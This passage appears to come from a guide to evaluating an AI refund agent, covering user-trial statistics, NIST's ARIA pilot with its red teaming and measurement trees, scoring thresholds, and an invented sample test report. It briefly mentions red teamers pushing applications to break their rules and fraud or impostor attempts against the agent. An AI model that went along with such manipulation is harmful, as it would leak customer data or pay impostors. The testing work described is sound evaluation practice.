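
If each person does four tasks and the correlation is 0.1, the factor is 1.3. The shop then needs about 32 people (96 × 1.3 ÷ 4) for the wider margin and about 125 for the narrower one.

Comparing two groups is the most demanding aim. Suppose the shop wants to be able to detect a gap as large as the one that Seshadri and colleagues found between speakers of two American dialects, about 50% against 39%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, which testers call 80% power. The standard formula for the number of independent results per group is

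n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.39 × 0.61] ÷ (0.50 − 0.39)² ≈ 316

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With four tasks per person and a correlation of 0.1, the shop needs 316 × 1.3 ÷ 4, or about 103 people in each group. With only 40 people per group, it would miss a gap of this size more often than not. If the correlation is 0.3, the shop needs about 150 people per group, so the correlation is worth estimating in a pilot. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many people.

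A small company may not be able to afford 206 participants. It can still test 15 people from each group to find problems, and report that the test was too small to compare success rates.

### Recruiting, and what online panels leave out

Panels such as Prolific recruit participants quickly and let a researcher set quotas. But the people over 70 who fill a quota already take online surveys, so they are probably more comfortable with a chat window than other people their age. Panel members are also used to following written instructions, while the refund agent's most difficult customers may be those who skim them.

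Recruiting through professional networks introduces its own bias. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) recruited 101 doctors through social media and the mailing lists of academic medical centers. About half of them worked at such centers, and 47 used AI often or daily. Results from this group may not apply to doctors who rarely use AI.

The refund shop could use a panel for most of its participants and find the rest through its order records, contacting some by phone or letter. Community groups can help it reach people who write in a second language. It should pay people for their time and record how many invited people took part, since low participation among older customers would suggest that the agent may not suit them. The shop's own employees shouldn't take part, because they know the rules. The FDA likewise advises against using employees except in rare cases.

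### Setting the tasks, the comparison and the outcomes

The tasks should come from real complaints and include some in which the agent must refuse. The FDA recommends including rare tasks if a mistake could cause serious harm. For the shop, a rare task might involve a customer who has moved house and no longer remembers the postcode on the account.

Participants should get the facts in the form a customer would have them. If the task sheet reads "Order 4417, delivered on 3 May, 45 dollars", people may copy it into the chat. If they get a photo of the kettle and an order confirmation among other emails, they have to decide what to mention, and many conversations in the Oxford study went wrong at that step. A small pilot will show whether people understand the task. Bean and colleagues ran three pilots and changed their scenarios from the third person to the second.

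Asking people to rate finished answers is cheaper than having them use the agent. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people rated models' replies to 30 health questions from an internet forum for clarity, usefulness and trustworthiness. Such ratings help improve the wording of answers, but the raters never had to explain a problem to the model or act on its advice.

The comparison group shows whether a success rate is good or bad. Bean and colleagues needed one to find that people named a relevant condition more often without a chatbot. The shop could randomly assign half of its participants to the agent and half to the staff chat or web form the agent would replace. Alternatively, each person could use both, on different tasks and in random order. *First, do NOHARM* used this crossover design, which needs fewer people because each person's results are compared with their own.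 However, what people learn in the first half may affect their results in the second.

Before the first session, the shop should write down its main outcome, the groups it will compare, the number of participants and who counts as a dropout. For the refund agent, the main outcome could be whether the payment record and the handover match the rules at the end of the conversation. Observers can also record the time taken, the participant's view of the result, and close calls, such as a customer noticing a wrong amount just before confirming it. The FDA warns that people may make several errors without noticing any, so interviews can supplement observation but not replace it.

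Fixing the comparisons in advance prevents the shop from searching for a gap until it finds one. If there are no real differences, ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level still have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Plans sometimes have to change. A technical fault in the Oxford trial forced Bean and colleagues to replace 98 participants and change the rule for when to stop recruiting, and they reported both changes.

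### Protecting people when the agent may fail

Bean and colleagues used invented cases partly to limit the risk to participants. They obtained approval from a university ethics committee and informed consent from participants, stored the data under pseudonyms, and paid the people whose chatbot had failed to respond. They recommend testing models in more realistic conditions only after the models succeed with invented cases.

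The refund shop can follow the same order. In the first stage, participants use invented orders and dummy cards. The shop should tell them in the consent form that they are talking to an AI system, that it may give wrong information or stop working, what the shop will record, and that they can leave at any time without losing their payment. The same form covers sessions with injected faults if it mentions that parts of the system may fail, and it doesn't need to specify which parts.

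Afterwards, someone should correct any false information the agent gave participants. This matters more in medicine, where a participant might go home believing that a sudden severe headache only needs rest, but an invented refund rule could also mislead someone about a real purchase.

In the second stage, real customers use the agent with their own orders. A member of staff should approve each payment, every customer should have an easy way to reach a person, and the shop should cover any loss the agent causes. The shop should decide beforehand what would end the trial immediately, such as the agent disclosing another customer's address even once. Asking customers to opt in is fairer to them, although those who agree will probably be more comfortable with AI than those who decline.

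To compare groups, the shop has to ask users about characteristics such as age, first language or disability. It should make these questions optional, store the answers separately from names and orders, and delete them when the analysis is finished.

### Analyzing the results by group

The analysis should keep everyone in the group the shop assigned them to and count abandoned conversations as failures. Suppose that out of 400 conversations, 300 end in the correct outcome, 60 end in a wrong one and customers abandon 40. Leaving out the abandoned conversations would raise the success rate from 75% to 83%. Bean and colleagues excluded people who dropped out, but the 101 who left after the first survey were spread fairly evenly over the four groups, so excluding them probably didn't distort the comparison much.

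When people complete several tasks each, the confidence intervals have to account for this, either by averaging each person's results first or by using a statistical model that includes the person. Bean and colleagues treated their 600 answers per group as independent, although many people gave two. If the correlation between answers from the same person were 0.1, this would make their intervals only about 4% too narrow. With four tasks per person, the error would be about 14%.

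If the shop recruits 103 people per group and measures success rates of 50% and 39%, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 19 points. That is good evidence of a gap but a poor estimate of its size. If the measured gap were 4 points instead, the interval would include zero but also gaps of up to about 12 points, so the shop couldn't conclude that the agent serves both groups equally well. The shop should therefore decide in advance how large a gap it would tolerate, and check whether the interval rules out anything larger.

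The shop should report the raw gap before adjusting for age or experience with AI, because the raw gap describes what the customers in each group got. An adjusted figure helps to explain the gap. The failed conversations can then show what to fix. If second-language writers give the right postcode but take "store credit" to mean a refund to their credit card, the shop should reword the question and repeat those tasks with new participants from the same group.

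## Combining the results into a report

The refund shop now has results from boundary tests, stress tests and a trial with users, and they may conflict. Whoever decides on the release won't read a thousand traces, so the shop needs a short report that supports a decision and still shows any weakness serious enough to change it.

### NIST's pilot with seven applications

The fullest public example of combining such results comes from NIST's ARIA program. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organizations submitted seven applications. These were chatbots that gave information, so the pilot shows little about agents that spend money or change records.

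NIST replaced dangerous situations with harmless ones, so that it could test for leaks, for instance, without using private data. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, explain what each scenario stands in for:

| Scenario | The application's job | Risk it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing later episodes | Giving out restricted information |
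| Meal Planner | Fit recipes to diets and allergies | Serving some groups of people worse than others |
| Pathfinder | Plan a trip | Stating false information with confidence |

Each application went through three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST sent fixed prompts, such as a request for hamburgers and hot dogs suitable first for a vegetarian and then for a guest with a nut allergy. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to suggest a drive from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used it for a meal, a trip or a TV series of their own choosing. The shop's equivalents are its scripted tests, its tests with dishonest customers and its trial.

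Two kinds of judgment were then made about what happened. The first came from trained annotators, who asked the same kinds of question about conversations from all three levels. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) chose this approach in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* so that differences between the levels would stand out. According to NIST (2025), seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 conversations. Most of the annotations concerned risk and usefulness, and only 65 concerned the quality of the content.

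Annotators recorded a violation if the application released forbidden information or withheld permitted information, so an application couldn't do well by refusing everything. They reached a verdict in 630 answers and reported a violation in 185 of them (29%). In a second set, which NIST calls calibrated, the share was 49 of 267 (18%). The sets may cover different conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole difference. Still, either figure alone would look more certain than it is. In *The Role of Annotation in ARIA*, Amironesei says the process has to account for the annotators' subjectivity.

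The second kind of judgment came from the testers. Field testers rated the information from 1 to 7 on scales such as inaccurate to accurate, and said whether they would cook the meal or take the trip. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, and how often a success was obvious. The refund shop could adapt the field testers' question about what they would do next by asking customers whether they would contact the shop again about the same refund.

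### How a measurement tree combines the answers

NIST combined these judgments using measurement trees, which *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) defines. The individual answers sit at the bottom of a tree, and each point above them summarizes the points directly below. The designers choose what each point represents and how to calculate its summary. In the pilot, every answer became a number from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk.

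The meal planner shows how the calculation works. In model testing, the annotators' answers to five questions produced scores of 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, with an average of 6.30. In red teaming, the annotators' score was 3.74 and the testers' was 3.05, and their average was 3.39. In field testing, scores of 3.56 and 2.03 produced 2.80. The overall score is the highest of the three levels, 6.30. NIST published trees for three applications:

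| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (highest) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Averaging the three levels would have given the meal planner 4.2 and made it look much less risky. Taking the highest score keeps the worst level visible, but it makes the overall score depend on whichever level has the worst data. Greenberg and colleagues note that the meal planner's high scores came from small samples. The rule also hides changes at the other levels, so the meal planner's red-teaming score could rise from 3.39 to 6.30 without affecting the overall score.

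The results at each level are more informative than the total. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three explanations for why the meal planner did poorly in scripted tests but got good ratings from users. The users may have missed problems that the annotators noticed, the application may handle single scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. Each explanation would call for a different response, and the only way to tell which is right is to read the conversations.

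The TV guide had the opposite pattern: its highest score was in field testing. Its users gave middling ratings for helpfulness and completeness, but their answers about spoilers produced a risk score of 0, while the annotators' score for violations in field testing was 3.26. Some users may not have recognized spoilers, or the annotators may have counted the withholding of permitted information as a violation.

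At least one part of the trees looks uninformative. The three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for superfluous information in field testing, and all three scored 4.69 in red teaming. A travel planner, a TV guide and a meal planner are unlikely to be so similar, so these scores may reflect the method more than the applications. Greenberg and colleagues nevertheless list superfluous content among the recurring risks.

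NIST acknowledges several limits of the pilot. The trees measure only one quality, whether an application is valid and reliable, and they don't show uncertainty. NIST warns against comparing the trees because each covers a different application and task. Its staff didn't match the questions to the quality they wanted to measure until after the testing. NIST plans to do this at the design stage in future, and to explore weights and ways of carrying uncertainty up the tree.

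In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation of an AI application. Its main difference from the 2025 report is that it helps others plan their own evaluations, rather than recording what NIST did in one pilot.

### One score or several

Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible, told GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough for systems this complex. The trees are a compromise, because a reader can start with the overall score and then look at its parts.

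There is a good case for a single score. A buyer choosing among 20 agents has to rank them, and a release is a yes-or-no decision. Managers who receive separate results will still weigh them against one another, but probably without writing down the weights. A formula at least lets others see and dispute the weights.

Separate results often can't rank two applications. Greenberg and colleagues prove that trees with the same structure and the same kinds of summary can be partially ordered, provided that each summary can be ordered. One tree ranks below another only if none of its points has a higher value than the matching point in the other. With dozens of points, each application will usually be better at something, so the trees alone can't rank them.

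A single score can hide a dangerous weakness behind a good average, even if it covers only safety. Rabanser and colleagues calculate their safety score by subtracting the risk from 1, and count a medium-severity violation half as much as one of the highest severity. An agent with medium-severity violations in 2% of runs therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one with highest-severity violations in 1% of runs. For a shop with 1,000 chats a week, the first agent might send 20 customers a slightly wrong amount, while the second might give 10 strangers access to somebody's account.

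Averaging safety with other qualities would hide even more. Suppose safety made up a quarter of an overall score, and an agent's safety fell from 0.99 to 0.90 because it now committed the worst kind of violation in a tenth of its runs. A rise in robustness from 0.80 to 0.89 would cancel this out. Rabanser and colleagues therefore average only consistency, predictability and robustness, and treat any drop in safety as a violation of a hard constraint. They also advise users to look at the individual measures that matter for their application.

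A profile with minimum levels works in the same way. The shop sets a minimum for each important quality, and strength in one can't make up for a shortfall in another. Here are two invented versions of the refund agent:

| | Minimum | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outcomes | 95% | 99% | 96% |
| Identity checks made | 99% | 94% | 100% |
| Correct outcomes when tools fail | 85% | 97% | 88% |
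| Average | | 96.7% | 94.7% |

Version 1 has the better average, but it skips the identity check in 6% of cases. Weights don't easily solve this. Even if identity checks made up half of the total and the other two qualities a quarter each, both versions would score 96%. Minimum levels would rule out version 1 regardless of its other results.

Minimum levels also have drawbacks. A 95% minimum fails an agent that scores 94.9% and passes one that scores 95.1%, although chance could easily produce that gap. Each added minimum also makes a good agent more likely to miss one by bad luck. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of eight independent minimums, it will miss at least one about a third of the time (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%). The shop should therefore set few minimums and run larger tests for those. If it repeats a failed test, it should combine both results, because keeping only the better one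 could let a poor agent through.

The shop also has to choose the levels itself, since Schwartz and colleagues state that NIST doesn't define thresholds. Its employees' error rate is a reasonable starting point for ordinary refunds, and the largest loss it could bear is a better one for fraud. It should choose the levels before testing, or it may be tempted to set them just below the results. Even an agent that meets every minimum may fail in situations that nobody thought to test. Rabanser and colleagues compare such thresholds to the certification of aircraft, but warn that a company could use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early.

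Minimum levels can exclude the versions that nobody should release, and a weighted score can then help choose among the rest.

### What published reports leave out

Published results often lack the details needed to interpret them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting for repeating the test, such as the temperature or the prompt format. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none.

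The audit relies on databases of collected results, so some of the missing details may exist in papers or code that nobody entered. Such gaps are less likely to account for its findings about independent checks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

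Academic papers have similar gaps. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the tests, and only 21.2% of the full texts about reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. The paper also estimates that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general when the studies tested particular models. A shop makes the same mistake if it writes that "the agent is safe" after testing one version with one set of instructions.

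Several groups have proposed remedies. Gringras and Salahshoor offer VERSIO-AI, a checklist of 13 items about the model and its settings. Reuel and colleagues used 52 papers and interviews with practitioners to build a framework that covers an evaluation from design to publication. They also trace each score to the part of the benchmark and the scoring rule that produced it. *EvalCards* (2025) sorts the reporting problems found in 68 papers into reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological dangers, notes that some developers describe a model as "above human average" without saying which humans they mean.

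Official guidance is still in development. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced in July that a network of government institutes from ten members, including the United States, the European Union and Japan, had completed its first guidance on best practice. NIST has outlined a draft standard for testing AI systems that would fit with those of ISO and its partner organization, the IEC.

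Most of these proposals serve readers who compare models or check research. The refund shop's report has a narrower purpose, and ten items will cover it:

1. The versions of the model, instructions, tools and control software, including the reasoning setting, and the dates of the tests.
2. Who ran the tests, and whether anyone else has repeated them.
3. How the testers chose the tasks. Failures from a search for weak points don't give a failure rate.
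4. The number of tasks, and of runs per task.
5. The grader, the share of violations it catches and its false-alarm rate.
6. The kinds and levels of stress, with the normal result beside each.
7. The participants in each group, how the shop recruited them and how many dropped out.
8. The uncertainty of every figure that affects the decision.
9. The worst failures, described in words.
10. What nobody tested.

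Descriptions of individual failures and the list of untested risks are the easiest parts of the report to skip because the testing software doesn't produce them. But a manager will learn more from one described failure than from extra decimal places in a consistency score, and readers can't tell from the results alone which risks were not tested.

### A sample report for the refund agent

The following report is invented, and so are all its figures. A percentage meets its minimum only if the whole confidence interval does.

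| Refund agent, version 14 | Test report, 27 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Decision | **Restrict.** The agent may go into service once the payment tool refuses every order past day 30 and the control software passes a chat to an employee after the first failed identity check. |
| System | Model version of 3 November with reasoning on; instructions of 6 November; four tools. The control software retries lookups but never payments. |
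| Testers | Shop employees, 9 to 20 November, on a copy with invented customers. Nobody outside the shop has repeated the tests. |
| Choice of tasks | A random sample of last year's complaints, boundary tests from the three rules, and attempts at fraud that employees wrote. |
| Grader | A program checked payments. A language model flagged leaks and skipped checks; on 200 labeled traces, it caught 91% of violations and wrongly flagged 4% of good runs. A person read every flagged run and all 300 fraud attempts. |
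| Stress | Correct outcomes fell from 96% to 91% with five irrelevant facts in the message and to 82% with ten. Old complaints rarely contain more than four. |
| Participants | 103 fluent and 103 second-language writers, four tasks each. An online panel supplied 150 people and the order records 56. Abandoned chats count as failures. |
| Worst failures | On day 31, the agent sometimes counted from the day after delivery and paid. Many second-language writers gave the postcode of the delivery address instead of the one on the account, and the agent ended the chat without offering help. |
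| Not tested | Other languages, screen readers, instructions hidden in uploaded photos, and how the same people would have fared with the staff chat. |

| Measure | Minimum | Result (95% interval) | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outcomes: 300 past complaints, one run each | 90% | 97% (94 to 98%) | Yes |
| Refusals on day 31: 3 tests, 50 runs each | 95% | 94% (89 to 97%) | No |
| Manager asked above 200 dollars: 2 tests, 50 runs each | 95% | 100% (96 to 100%) | Yes |
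| Leaks or payments to impostors: 300 different attempts | None | None (up to about 1%) | Yes |
| Double payments after a lost reply: 100 tasks | None | None (up to about 3%) | Yes |
| Correct outcomes when the payment tool fails: 100 tasks | 80% | 91% (84 to 95%) | Yes |
| Gap between fluent (84%) and second-language writers (71%) | At most 10 points | 13 points (7 to 19) | No |

The four success rates in the second table average 95.5%, and a manager who saw only that average might have released the agent without conditions. The agent missed two minimums, which leads to a restriction instead of a hold because the shop can contain both problems without relying on the agent's judgment. A date check in the payment tool will stop late payments regardless of how the agent counts the days.

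The second condition is less certain to work. Suppose 74 of the 119 failed conversations with second-language writers went wrong at the identity check. An employee might resolve most of those, but the other 45 had different causes. The shop should confirm the improvement with new participants. It should also run the missing comparison with the staff chat to find out whether second-language writers already get worse results from employees.

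A single leaked address would have put the release on hold. The shop could then have changed the lookup tool to reveal nothing until the identity check succeeds, and tested the agent again. If the agent had met every minimum, the shop could have released it without conditions and monitored its results in use.

### What should trigger a retest

The restrictions change the system, so the shop has to rerun the date and identity tests before it opens the chat to customers. After that, the report stays valid only while the agent and its surroundings remain much the same. Rabanser and colleagues recommend testing again over time even when nobody has changed the agent, since databases and the formats that tools use can change. The supplier may also change the model without announcing it, as may have happened in Simpson and colleagues' tests.

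| Trigger | What the shop reruns |
|---|---|
| New model or reasoning setting | All automated tests, then sessions with 15 people from each group |
| New instructions, tools or control software | Boundary tests and tests with failing tools |
| New rule, such as a 60-day limit at Christmas | New boundary tests for that rule, then all the old ones |
| A month without any known change | Boundary tests |
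| A new kind of request, or many more of a rare kind | A fresh random sample of complaints |
| A leak, a double payment or a successful fraud | The agent stops paying; the incident becomes a test, and the shop reruns all tests of the rule involved |

A rise in ordinary failures should also trigger a retest, but the shop needs to know how large a rise is unusual. The test's 97% rate of correct outcomes implies about 30 failures in a week of 1,000 chats, but the interval around that result runs from about 16 to 56, which is too wide for setting an alarm threshold. The shop should instead have employees check the outcomes of the first month's chats and base the threshold on the failure rate they find. If that rate is also 30 a week, the count will rarely exceed 46 by chance, since that is three standard deviations higher.
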